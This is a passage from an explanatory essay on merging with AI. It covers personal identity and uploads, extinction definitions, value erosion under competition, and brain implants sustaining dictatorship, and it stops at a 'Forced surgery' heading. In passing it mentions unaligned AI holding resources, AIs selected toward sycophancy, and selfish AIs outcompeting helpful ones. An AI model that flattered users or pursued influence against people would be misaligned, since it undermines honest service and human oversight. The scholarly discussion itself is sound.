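The philosopher Derek Parfit thought people worry too much about whether the survivor is really them. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) explains why, using Parfit's comparison between persons and nations. Once historians know what happened to England's people, territory and laws after the Norman Conquest of 1066, they have nothing further to discover about whether it remained the same nation. They can only decide how much continuity to require. Parfit thought the same was true of people, unless each of us has something like an indivisible soul, which he didn't believe.

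Suppose a company uploads your mind to a computer, and this is as good for you as ordinary survival. Now suppose it also uploads your mind to a second computer. The two uploads can't both be you, because they are two separate people, and neither has a better claim to be you than the other. So strictly speaking you no longer exist. Yet the second upload took nothing away from the first, and it would be absurd to count two uploads as death if one is as good as survival. Parfit concluded that what matters is whether someone continues your memories, plans and character, and that whether this person is you doesn't matter in itself.

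This should be some comfort to Jake, whose android will carry on most of what he cared about. But it also weakens the usual reason for wanting an upload. Weir points out that transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human limits, typically hope to live on for centuries themselves. That hope makes sense only if identity matters a great deal, but their argument that they could live on in a machine relies on Parfit's shallower account of identity. Parfit thought that only modest concern for whoever continues our mental lives was reasonable, and less as their mental links to us weaken.

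The dilemma doesn't apply to someone who merges to keep the world safe for their grandchildren, because they can achieve that without surviving themselves. But someone conscious must still be there at the end, and Parfit's argument can't establish that anyone will be.

Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" to anyone tempted by Merge. They want regulators to require sellers to disclose the dispute about identity, much as counsellors inform patients before a genetic test. They also advise adding AI alongside healthy brain tissue rather than replacing it. People would give up fairly little by following this advice, since a chip can add useful abilities without removing anything.

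### From private deaths to an existential catastrophe

If everyone merges, Schneider's doubt about consciousness is more serious for the species than her doubt about personal identity. Suppose a conscious successor who is somebody else replaces each person alive. Billions would have died, most of them without meaning to, which is horrifying. But the world would still contain people who fall in love and make discoveries, and ordinary deaths and births also replace nearly everyone over a century. Humanity's potential for a good future could survive. If the successors feel nothing, nobody is left to have a good future, however much activity continues on the planet, as in the world without conscious beings that Bostrom has imagined.

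Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, shows that the answer also depends on what "we" are. If continuous memory makes us who we are, an event that broke everyone's chain of memories would itself be an existential risk. If we are living organisms, humanity could go extinct if people replaced everything except their nervous systems with machinery, even if they felt fine and planned to grow new bodies later. Sauchelli suspects that many researchers on existential risk wouldn't call that extinction, and the word does seem odd here.

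Private losses of consciousness would become an existential catastrophe only if nearly everyone replaced the relevant parts of their brain and nobody could detect or reverse the loss.

Merging could end the species only if almost everyone merged, which is a long way off. If nine in ten of the world's eight billion people became zombies, some 800 million would remain, about as many as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century, and they could rebuild if the others left them room. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres recounts why Parfit cared so much about those last survivors. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war removes all future generations.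 Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if humanity lasted another 10 million years.

People would also have to miss what was happening. A chip that dulled experience in ways patients could describe would worry their doctors and probably never reach most of the public. A chip that preserved behavior perfectly but produced no experience would be dangerous, because its owner would still describe the taste of coffee and recommend the operation to friends. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives who behave normally with partly replaced brains, few will seriously doubt that those friends and relatives are conscious. He expects the doubt to seem as offensive as calling people of another ethnicity zombies. His prediction is plausible, and it could come true even if he is wrong that chips can support consciousness.

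The loss would be permanent if the original tissue was gone and nobody brought conscious humans back. A society of non-conscious copies might still have frozen embryos and the skill to raise children from them. But its members would behave just like conscious people, so they would find no evidence that anything had gone wrong.

These conditions make one another more likely, because people who don't detect a loss won't be put off by it or try to undo it. Multiplying the three probabilities as if they were independent would therefore underestimate the risk. Even so, the scenario requires chips that copy brain tissue almost perfectly yet feel nothing, which are impossible if Chalmers is right. It looks unlikely and is certainly remote. Even if nobody ever solved the puzzle of consciousness, a large population that kept its own brains would help protect the species, because it would prevent universal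 uptake and leave conscious people to start again.

### Whether replacement counts as extinction

Suppose instead that the successors are conscious and live well, but *Homo sapiens* no longer exists. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which our species dies out, from "final" extinction, in which it dies out without leaving successors. An essay by Torres in Salon (2023) also describes "normative" extinction, in which our successors lack some important attribute. If that attribute is consciousness, a planet of zombies would be an example.

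People who say they oppose human extinction may want opposite things, because they define humanity differently. Bostrom has defined it as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Torres notes in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) that under this definition, taken literally, an AI could kill every person alive without causing human extinction, because the AI would count as humanity. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include our descendants, biological or not, only if their moral status is at least comparable to ours.

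Transhumanists see no loss if worthwhile successors replace humans. Bostrom argues that what we have reason to value doesn't depend on belonging to a particular species, so changing into something else might be very desirable. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further, arguing that if artificial beings could live much better lives with the same resources, people should arrange their own extinction to make way for them.

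Torres calls such views "pro-extinctionist". In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Torres separates technologies that improve human life from those that would replace it, and puts Altman's merge in the second group. Torres expects the very rich to reserve uploading for themselves and leave everyone else behind. The essay also describes uploaded minds sharing memories until they dissolve into one hive mind. Nobody knows how uploads would live, or whether there will be any.

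In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* survives, but there is no more science, music or complex language, and many people would say that humanity had ended. Evidently the survival of the species is not enough for humanity to continue. Finneron-Burns nevertheless thinks it is necessary, and would count humanity as over if uploads replaced us, even if they could do everything we do. Who writes the music might make no difference from an impersonal point of view, but it can matter to us that humans do.

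Sauchelli finds this unpersuasive without a further reason why kinship should matter so much. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species do come from particular attachments, namely those of the last few generations. People often act on such attachments, and parents who would refuse to exchange their child for a happier one aren't making a mistake about value. But these attachments give the living a reason to keep humanity going, and they may weaken if later generations feel at home among uploads. James Fanciullo denies that humanity has a value of its own beyond the welfare of future lives. If he is right, flourishing successors would make up for the end of the species, though not for any harm done to people along the way.

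Torres's objection to the merge is strongest if people have no real choice about it, or if those who refuse become disposable. Torres broadly accepts what *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* calls an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On this view, there would be nothing bad about the species fading away because everyone freely stopped having children. A painless and truly voluntary change into other beings would be hard to condemn for the same reason, although Torres also has some sympathy for views that count the loss of humanity as a further evil.

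Most transhumanists would agree that nobody should have to merge. Turner and Schneider note that transhumanists have always wanted enhancement to be optional. However, Torres quotes Kurzweil's warning that anyone who declines to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". If Kurzweil is right, a law that lets people refuse won't be enough to protect them.

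## How competition could remove what people value

Kurzweil's warning to people who decline to upgrade could come true even if no government forced anyone to merge. If merged people earned and built more, everyone else would gradually lose influence, and many who hated the idea might merge just to keep their jobs. Merged people would then face the same pressure from each other, because whoever gave up a little more of what makes life worth living could get a little further ahead.

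Value erosion is the gradual loss of what people care about because those who give it up outcompete those who keep it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* credits the term to Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind to lead its work on frontier safety and governance. Dafoe wrote in 2020 that in the race to build AI, a company that takes time over safety may fall behind one that cuts corners. He thought competition could also erode anything else people value that gets in the way of winning, and might already be eroding privacy and relative equality worldwide. In the long run, the countries, companies or AIs that spread furthest might have bad values and lock them in.

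Value erosion can happen even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants, which makes it a different problem from misaligned AI. The owners would still be competing, and might feel forced to ask for things they regretted. It can also happen without a dictator, so there may be nobody to overthrow. Value erosion differs from ordinary moral change too, because people lose something they still care about, or lose the means to protect it. When people came to oppose slavery, by contrast, they changed their minds and would have defended their new view. This distinction is less clear if competition also changes what people want, since their descendants may not miss what was lost.

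### Changes that nobody chose

Assadi uses a broader term, "evolutionary future", for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody had chosen it.

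Farming also eventually led to medicine and universities, so a future nobody chose isn't always bad. It is an existential catastrophe only if it turns out drastically worse than what people could have had.

Dafoe told the podcast 80,000 Hours that technology only opens a door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". His best example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who restored the rule of the samurai and, by his account, paid gunmakers to stop making guns. Historians dispute how far Japan gave up guns, but it clearly fell far behind Europe in weapons. The sea protected it for about two centuries, until Commodore Perry arrived from the United States in 1853 with steamships and cannon. Within about 15 years, Japan had abandoned its old order and begun to industrialise.

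Modern countries seem less constrained by competition. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, which Assadi thinks makes them less competitive. They have this freedom because incomes are far above subsistence, which leaves room for expensive choices, and because technology changes so fast that competition rarely has time to eliminate uncompetitive practices. Assadi doubts that the freedom will last, since both protections could disappear if growth and invention slowed.

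### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagined how competition might remove what people value even as technology improved. In the scenario he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", some people upload their minds and make many copies. Engineers then learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as those that handle arithmetic or language, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules built to a common standard are compatible with more of the others, so they earn more, and the standards spread.

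In Bostrom's scenario, an upload first rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that scans its goals and runs its life. Some uploads would rather do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. Whether or not an upload that outsources this much is still the same person, the process could end with modules trading with modules and nobody conscious anywhere. Bostrom fears this outcome, a rich and brilliant society with nobody to enjoy it, though he does not object to minds made of silicon.

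In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, the workers stay conscious but have nothing to enjoy. People evolved to like jokes, games, parenting and friendship because these once helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a future economy, the winners might be minds that do only "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Population growth could make both scenarios much harsher. Average incomes have risen for two centuries because economies have grown faster than populations. People have fewer children than they could, and children take years to grow up. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would be ready to work at once. If one upload copied itself every week and all its copies did the same, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 weeks. No economy could keep up, so incomes would fall until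 the typical copy could barely pay for the computer it ran on, and copies that worked fewer hours might not be able to pay for theirs.

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Mental functions can be separated and traded.
2. Handing them over, or giving up enjoyment, makes a mind more productive.
3. Those who refuse lose ground to those who don't.
4. Nothing stops the process.

Merging with AI could start the process without uploads, since a person who lets an AI do their planning has already outsourced it. Bostrom uses the two scenarios to challenge the belief that evolution naturally leads somewhere good, and doesn't claim that either will happen. He argues that humanity's record of progress is weak evidence for that belief, because even if life had died out early on 99.9% of planets, the only observers would be on planets where it had gone well.

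### A small advantage over many years

Suppose one group has 99% of the world's resources and keeps a way of life it loves, with long holidays and plenty of time for children. Its resources grow 4.5% a year. The other 1% of resources belong to a group that has dropped all this and grows 5% a year. They draw level after *t* years, when

0.99 × 1.045^*t* = 0.01 × 1.05^*t*

which gives *t* = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.05 ÷ 1.045), or about 960 years. After roughly another 960, the two groups have swapped places and the holiday-makers hold 1%.

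If the growth rates were 90% and 100% a year, the groups would draw level after about 90 years. The holidays reduce the growth rate by a tenth in both cases, but with faster growth the groups draw level in less than a tenth of the time. If AI sped up growth that much, governments might have only decades, rather than centuries, to notice a problem.

The slower group never gets poorer in this example. Bostrom distinguishes between losing all your resources and holding a shrinking share of a growing total. He thinks even a shrinking share would be a disaster, because the fast growers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. People who care more about whether good lives continue than about how many there are may find this much less alarming, as long as the fast growers leave the slower group alone.

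The growth in the example also couldn't last until the two groups were equally rich. At the lower rates, the slower group would by then be about 2.5 billion billion times richer than when it started, which is hard to reconcile with any physical limit. If growth stopped when the slower group was a million times richer, after about 314 years, the faster group would still have only a little over 4% of the total. A small difference in growth rates may therefore matter less than a war or a race for unclaimed resources, in which a slight lead could decide the outcome.

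### Whether minds that enjoy life could still compete

Bostrom admits that minds might work best when they keep roughly human bundles of abilities. A mathematics module may need a language module made to fit it, and both may need a matching executive module. He points to the economics of the firm, including Ronald Coase's 1937 article, which explained that companies employ people, instead of buying every task on the market, partly because finding suppliers and agreeing terms is costly. Minds might keep their abilities together for the same reason. Today's leading AI models give this some support, since they handle language, mathematics and planning in a single network, although they also use outside programs. But brains had to work within the limits of neurons. Once engineers can copy modules freely and connect them at high speed, Bostrom sees no good reason to expect the best design to resemble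 a human mind.

Consciousness may be harder to remove than Nick Bostrom feared. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks it's an open question whether every intelligent agent that can reflect on itself is conscious to some degree. If so, competition couldn't remove consciousness without also removing useful intelligence. Joy isn't obviously tied to intelligence in this way, so Bostrom's "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, in which joy disappears, looks more plausible than the one in which consciousness does.

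Play might survive as a signal. A peacock's tail is proof of health because a sick bird couldn't grow one, and people may dance, joke and throw parties partly to show off qualities that are hard to see. Bostrom has three doubts about this. Many such displays exist to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need. Better ways of proving one's qualities may also appear. Banks already trust an account statement more than a Rolex as evidence of wealth, and future auditors might inspect a mind directly. Finally, some displays are worthless in themselves, like the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed their own wealth to outdo each other.

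Beren Millidge is more hopeful. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), he argues that fierce competition produced human values. People who cooperate can beat people who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection and kindness, along with anger at cheats. He also points to plankton, which compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean yet remain very diverse.

Millidge says that such values develop only under certain conditions. The competitors must have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. They also can't be clever enough to calculate, every time, whether cheating would benefit them, or they would have no use for a rule such as "don't steal". Millidge thinks AIs will probably have better memories than humans and plan over longer periods, which would encourage them to cooperate. But a few AIs might become far more powerful than the rest,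 or AIs might be clever enough to make that calculation every time. Merging could also make such values less useful, because fairness and honesty govern dealings between separate people, and Millidge thinks AIs may combine into larger minds. He would like humans to join this society through brain-computer interfaces so that they aren't left out. But unmerged humans would be far weaker than the other members, and Carlsmith notes that being good at cooperating doesn't make someone kind to the weak.

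For now, humans have the advantage of deciding which AIs spread. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that natural selection made animals selfish, whereas people select AI for usefulness, so it tends to be submissive and even sycophantic. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) built a mathematical model that suggests how long this might last. Copies of one AI share software and computers, so a single failure can disable many at once. If people first restore the AIs that have helped them, selection can favour helpfulness even though helping uses up resources.

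In the model, the insurance becomes worthless if people can't tell helpful AIs from selfish ones well enough, or if AIs become good enough at recovering by themselves. Checking on AIs also takes effort, but everybody shares the benefit, so people may leave the job to others. Lo and Zhao find that even if some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to keep the human population from declining. The model leaves out a great deal, but it undercuts the idea that AI will stay friendly simply because it started out dependent on people.

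### Copying the winners

The slower group in the growth example could put off its holidays and grow at 5% too. It would then keep its 99% share indefinitely and could enjoy itself later. Assadi traces this kind of argument to a 2012 post in which Carl Shulman suggested that people with good values might compete hard until they were safe from rivals and then turn to living well.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. He cites an argument by Jessica Taylor that if the humans split into 99 equal groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI. Humans would therefore keep 99% between them. The argument works only if good values don't make their holders worse at competing.

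Carlsmith gives several reasons why decent people might lose to their competitors. They may refuse to lie or cheat, and may have to spend resources protecting frail human bodies. The most worrying competitors he describes are "locusts", beings that want only to grow and consume. Locusts might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. People who wanted to live in that galaxy couldn't copy the locusts without destroying it.

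Locusts would also be impossible to bargain with. Both sides in an ordinary arms race would prefer to spend less, so a treaty they could trust would help them both, but locusts want growth for its own sake and would have no reason to sign one. Such beings might never exist, since someone would have to create them or competition would have to produce them gradually. Ruthless groups have a more familiar advantage in extortion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a group that values many lives, including its own members', can't credibly threaten to destroy them, so new means of blackmail would favour callous groups.

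Merging also makes it harder to copy rivals now and enjoy life later. People can stop copying a rival's savings rate whenever they like, but if they copy a rival's decision to let an AI set their priorities, they may no longer want to stop. Bostrom suggests a "safety pact", in which you let people you trust, or an earlier copy of yourself, reverse a change if they think you would have rejected it beforehand. This might work well for a single upgrade, but under constant competition, a rival who skipped the review would get ahead each time.

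### What could stop the process

Assadi describes three ways to escape an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that pay but that nobody wants. Countries could achieve the same through strong coordination. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its rivals, as hunter-gatherers on the remote Andaman Islands once did because farmers couldn't reach them. If these are the only escapes, then:

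P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi offers no estimates, but the formula can be illustrated with invented ones. If the three probabilities were 70%, 60% and 60%, the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 25%, assuming that humanity neither went extinct nor lost control to AI first. If each escape instead had an 80% chance of succeeding, even after the others had failed, the minimum would be only 0.8%. So a person needs to be quite confident about the distant future to dismiss the danger. Value erosion is less likely than an evolutionary future, though, because competition might produce something good, as Millidge hopes.

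Coordination without a ruler sometimes works. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, stopped overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one place each day, and they policed the system themselves. Governments also agreed to limit the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. AI might help by negotiating for people or checking that everyone keeps their promises.

It might equally help people cheat. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest to write nuclear weapons inspection software that looked honest but concealed fraud. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

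Researchers also disagree about how competition between countries affects the way they treat their own citizens. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Morgan MacInnes argued, in work with Dafoe, that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their people. Liam Patell replied with a model in which citizens' welfare can survive under some conditions, such as when only two states compete. That condition is narrow, but the model shows that competition between states doesn't always lead to the worst result.

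### Bostrom's remedy and its danger

Bostrom considered preventing ruthless minds from arising but decided it wouldn't work, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and no ethical policy could remove them. He instead proposed changing which kinds of minds succeed. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their own abilities. People would still outsource the tasks where doing so helped most.

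He gave three reasons why a free market wouldn't achieve this by itself. Powerful, ruthless minds might rob the others, openly or by influencing the law. Over long periods, some people who valued a rich life would stop valuing it, or have offspring who didn't. And a million people might want happy, conscious beings to exist in the distant future, but each would see that their contribution made almost no difference and spend the money on something else.

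No single country could carry out the policy safely. In the growth example, a tax that cut the fast group's growth to 4.5% would freeze the shares at 99% and 1%. But a neighbouring country without the tax would still grow at 5% and gradually overtake the society that imposed it. Countries that foresaw this might drop the tax long before they fell behind. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution.

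Bostrom defines a singleton very broadly, as something that could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. Some of what Assadi calls strong coordination would therefore count as a singleton. A lasting defensive advantage would not count as one, so Bostrom's "only" is too strong if such an advantage is possible.

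Bostrom acknowledged that creating a singleton might raise the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who points out that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anybody, and that its rulers would see no evidence of a better way to live. Carlsmith worries about how much control this remedy would need even in good hands, because the authorities would have to foresee which new kinds of mind might outcompete the rest and stop them while they were still weak. He compares them to Cronus, the Greek god who swallowed his children so that none could overthrow him.

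The case for building a singleton right away looks weak, because value erosion would probably take decades at least and depends on four uncertain premises, while a world government could become oppressive within a few years. Assadi adds that if competition is strong enough to override people's choices, their efforts to stop it may achieve little.

Bostrom left open what anyone should do today. Assadi suggests that cooperation between governments may be more promising than a world government. Countries could, for instance, agree to limit how fast uploads copy themselves, which would remove much of the pressure that drives incomes down to subsistence in Bostrom's scenarios. With separate governments, people would also have somewhere to flee if their own turned on them.

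## Brain implants, altered wishes and lasting dictatorship

People will flee a bad government only if they want to leave, and a brain implant might take that wish away. Jack Rafferty (2021) argued that such implants could let dictatorships last forever, because a regime would use them to find out how its subjects felt about it and then change those feelings. Researchers can already decode some of the words people say silently to themselves. Doctors can also change what patients want by stimulating the brain, though they often do so unintentionally.

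### Decoding inner speech

Speech implants for paralysed people usually rely on attempted speech. The user tries to say a sentence, and software works out the words from activity in the motor cortex, even if no intelligible sound comes out. Attempting speech is tiring, so Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, tested whether people could imagine the words instead. All four participants had electrodes in the motor cortex. Three had ALS and one had had a stroke. Three of the four could still make sounds, though strangers couldn't understand them, and the fourth could move only his eyes.

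The participants started with seven short words, which they tried to say, imagined saying, heard or read. Random guesses would have been right one time in seven. For one woman with ALS, the software identified 98% of the words she tried to say and 73% of those she imagined saying. Imagined words produced much the same pattern of brain activity as attempted ones, only weaker. Software trained only on attempted speech could therefore decode some inner speech too, so an ordinary speech implant might pick up private words its designers never meant it to read.

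Three participants then imagined whole sentences. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the software's error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two of the three also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and error rates ranged from 26% to 54%.

The participants imagined these sentences on request, so Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech they hadn't requested. They showed one woman three arrows to remember, and could partly decode the directions while she waited to reproduce them with a joystick. The signal grew stronger when she deliberately remembered the arrows as words, which suggests she had been repeating something like "up, right, up" in her head. Two other participants counted coloured shapes, and the numbers in the decoded output tended to rise as they counted. But when participants thought freely about a prompt, such as a favourite film quotation, the software produced mostly gibberish,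 with an occasional plausible phrase.

Kunz and colleagues tried two ways of keeping inner speech private. They trained software to treat inner speech as silence, and it still decoded attempted speech well on recorded data. They also tested a mental password, a keyword the user had to say silently before the system would decode inner speech. In a test with one participant, the system correctly detected whether she had said the keyword 98.75% of the time.

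These protections work if whoever runs the device wants to keep the user's thoughts private. A government that controlled the software could delete the password. Wearers would struggle to protect themselves because, as Haider points out in *Grey Matter’s Grey Areas*, many thoughts arise on impulse and people can't choose beforehand which ones a device will pick up. Thinking in a softer inner voice might make their thoughts harder to decode. In *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, Cohen and Zhang (2026) asked eight people in a brain scanner to imagine syllables loudly or softly, and the louder ones produced more activity in areas that control speech. The experiment didn't test whether softer syllables were harder to decode, so this defence is still a guess.

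### Electrodes that change what people want

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes inside the brain and a device sends pulses through them. To treat Parkinson's disease, they often target the subthalamic nucleus, a small region that helps control movement. It also plays a part in motivation and emotion, so treating a tremor can affect what a patient wants.

The clearest evidence concerns impulse-control disorders such as compulsive gambling, which dopamine drugs for Parkinson's can cause. The German guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* describes a study of 217 patients who had electrodes in this region. Of the 23 who already had such a disorder, 22 were free of it a year after surgery, but eight patients developed a new one. Stimulation allows doctors to cut the drugs, which helps explain the recoveries, but it can also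 make people more impulsive.

Mood can also change after deep brain stimulation. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (Lellis, Herbas and Silva, 2024) reviewed 11 studies and found that depression was the most frequent psychiatric disorder after the operation, while some patients became manic. In interviews for *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and relatives said the patient had become irritable, selfish or withdrawn. One relative said a man now cried straight away at emotional films, which he had never done before. Some of these changes faded within months and others lasted.

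Doctors who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder with electrodes want to change their patients' thoughts. According to *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, quieting obsessive thoughts can help people behave more in line with their own desires. So changing someone's wishes isn't always harmful. Much depends on whether they wanted the change, and a dictator would have no reason to ask for their consent.

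Even a device that only reads the brain can change its user. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the 15 Australians who had received an experimental implant for epilepsy. The implant recorded brain activity without stimulating the brain, learned to recognise the signs of an approaching seizure and sent a warning to a handheld unit. Four of the six felt more confident or more in control. One woman said the device had seemed alien at first but that "it became me", and that she had found herself through it. Another woman had coped with her epilepsy by pretending it didn't exist. Her unit was always beeping and showing red. She felt she had no control over what she would do, and became depressed.

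Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that six interviews can't show how common either reaction is. But the interviews suggest that a device can change how people see themselves just by giving them information about their own brains. Someone who felt that an implant had become part of her might resist having it removed, even if it served somebody else's interests.

Frederic Gilbert, who led the study, later warned that claims about stimulation and personality went beyond the data. He and two colleagues searched more than 1,500 articles and found plenty of theorising but only 64 first-hand studies of patients, 43 of which they judged not to support a direct link. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (2018), Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues agree that he raised an important question about the evidence, but they want to temper the concern without dismissing it.

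Some of the changes attributed to the electrodes may have happened anyway. Clinicians point out in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* that Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can also alter mood, judgment and personality. Patients' feelings before surgery seem to matter too. For *I Miss Being Me*, Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's and found that those who had felt most alienated by their illness tended to feel most estranged from themselves after the operation.

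Electrodes can clearly shift some people's drives and moods in directions doctors can't fully predict. This falls far short of making someone admire a particular politician.

### How implants might keep a dictatorship in power

Well before Rafferty, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote about what could make totalitarian rule last. In a 2005 summary of his argument on Econlib, he observed that the main totalitarian regimes had been fairly short-lived. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao's death. Caplan concluded that such regimes are most fragile when power passes to a new leader. He worried about technology that would remove this weakness, and about a world government.

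He set out the full argument in a book chapter, *The totalitarian threat* (2008). According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he thought such a regime might last longer if it had better surveillance, ways to engineer behaviour and longer-lived leaders, and if no free countries remained for its subjects to envy. He put the chance of a world totalitarian state that lasts at least a thousand years at 5% over the next millennium. When the book came out, however, he wrote on Econlib (2008) that it had "failed to scare me" and that only nuclear war gave him pause.

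Rafferty thinks Caplan was too relaxed. He says Caplan discussed brain scanning only briefly, as something that might matter over a thousand years, and overlooked brain stimulation.

Rafferty's own argument begins with people who hide their opinions. Cameras and phone taps can catch someone who complains, but not a careful official who despises the leader and never shows it. Rafferty expects future interfaces to detect attitudes as well as words, including some that people don't know they have. One of the main dangers to a dictator is that many people may be hiding the same opinion, and these interfaces would remove it. In December 1989, a crowd that officials had assembled in Bucharest to cheer Nicolae Ceaușescu began to boo him. The army changed sides the next day, and he was executed within the week.

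Next, stimulation would stop dissent from forming. A closed-loop device might cause pain or fear whenever it detected a forbidden thought. It might also reward obedience, or suppress anger at the state so that people never felt like rebelling. Rafferty imagines the police fitting captured rebels with implants that make them loyal, so that the rebels then lead the police to their friends. Crackdowns can turn the public against a regime, but a ruler who could "turn up the dial" would avoid much of that backlash.

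Such regimes would then stop falling, because their subjects wouldn't rebel and nuclear weapons would deter foreign armies. George Orwell and Caplan both thought that a totalitarian state would need to rule the whole world to be safe, because its people would otherwise compare their lives with those of freer neighbours. Rafferty replies that envy doesn't matter if the government can switch it off. He adds that ordinary dictators would have a strong reason to adopt these methods, simply to survive.

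Free countries would still sometimes collapse. Rafferty notes that democracies have rarely lasted more than a few centuries and have often come under authoritarian rule for a time. They have recovered because dictatorships fall too. If dictatorships became permanent, each collapse would be final, and no empty territory is left for founding new free countries. The world could become totalitarian one country at a time, without a conqueror or a world government.

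### What happens if dictatorships stop ending

Suppose that each year 1% of free states become dictatorships and 2% of dictatorships become free. The numbers settle down when equal numbers of states move each way. If *F* is the share of states that are free, this happens when

0.01*F* = 0.02(1 − *F*)

which gives *F* = 2/3. Individual countries keep rising and falling, but two thirds of them are free at any time.

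If dictatorships never end, no new free states replace those that fall. The share of the original states still free after *t* years is 0.99^*t*. Half have fallen after 69 years, about 37% remain free after 100 years, and 5% remain free after 300. The table compares these cases with two others, assuming that every state starts out free.

| Free states that fall each year | Dictatorships that end each year | Free after 100 years | Free after 300 years | Free in the long run |
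|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 68% | 67% | 67% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 39% | 12% | 9% |
| 1% | None | 37% | 5% | None |
| 0.1% | None | 90% | 74% | None |

Rafferty's dictatorships would do most of their damage even if they weren't permanent. If one in a thousand ended each year, the first century would look almost the same, although some countries would always be free. But if free states fell a tenth as often, about three quarters of them would still be free after 300 years, even if dictatorship were permanent.

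These rates are invented, and real ones aren't constant. Democracies tend to fall in waves, as many did in Europe between the world wars, and rich, long-established ones fall much less often than poor, new ones. Many dictatorships might also never master the technology. Suppose the world starts with two thirds of states free, and each year 2% of ordinary dictatorships still end and 0.5% become permanent. After 300 years, about 45% of states would be free, 19% would be ordinary dictatorships and 36% permanent ones. The permanent share would keep growing, but people would have centuries to find a way to stop it.

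Counting states also gives Luxembourg the same weight as India. Rafferty accepts that totalitarian states tend to stagnate. If a free country grew by 2% a year and an equally rich dictatorship by 1%, the free country would be about 2.7 times richer after a century. A few surviving free states might therefore hold much of the world's wealth and shape most of its future, though that would do little for people living under dictatorships. AI could change this if it let dictatorships innovate without giving anyone the freedom to think.

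Nuclear weapons protect only the few countries that have them, so Rafferty's case for permanence is weaker for other countries. Free states might also use brain-reading to protect themselves. Army officers could volunteer for tests of whether they would obey an illegal order to seize parliament, and leaders could prove that they weren't secretly breaking a treaty. This would be risky, because a government could use the same tests to check whether officers were loyal to it rather than to the constitution. But if the tests worked, free states might fall less often.

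Rafferty also made a rough estimate of the chance of a lasting worldwide dictatorship of this kind arising in the next hundred years. He gave a 70% chance that suitable interfaces become widespread, a 30% chance that some government then uses them to control its people, a 5% chance that this kind of rule spreads worldwide, a 90% chance that it reaches nearly everyone, and a 90% chance that it lasts indefinitely. Multiplied together, these give about 0.85%. He meant the figures to be cautious, but 70% looks high when only hundreds of people control computers through implants. The 5% is little more than a guess, and changing it to 1% or 10% would change the result to about 0.17% or 1.7%.

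### Forced surgery

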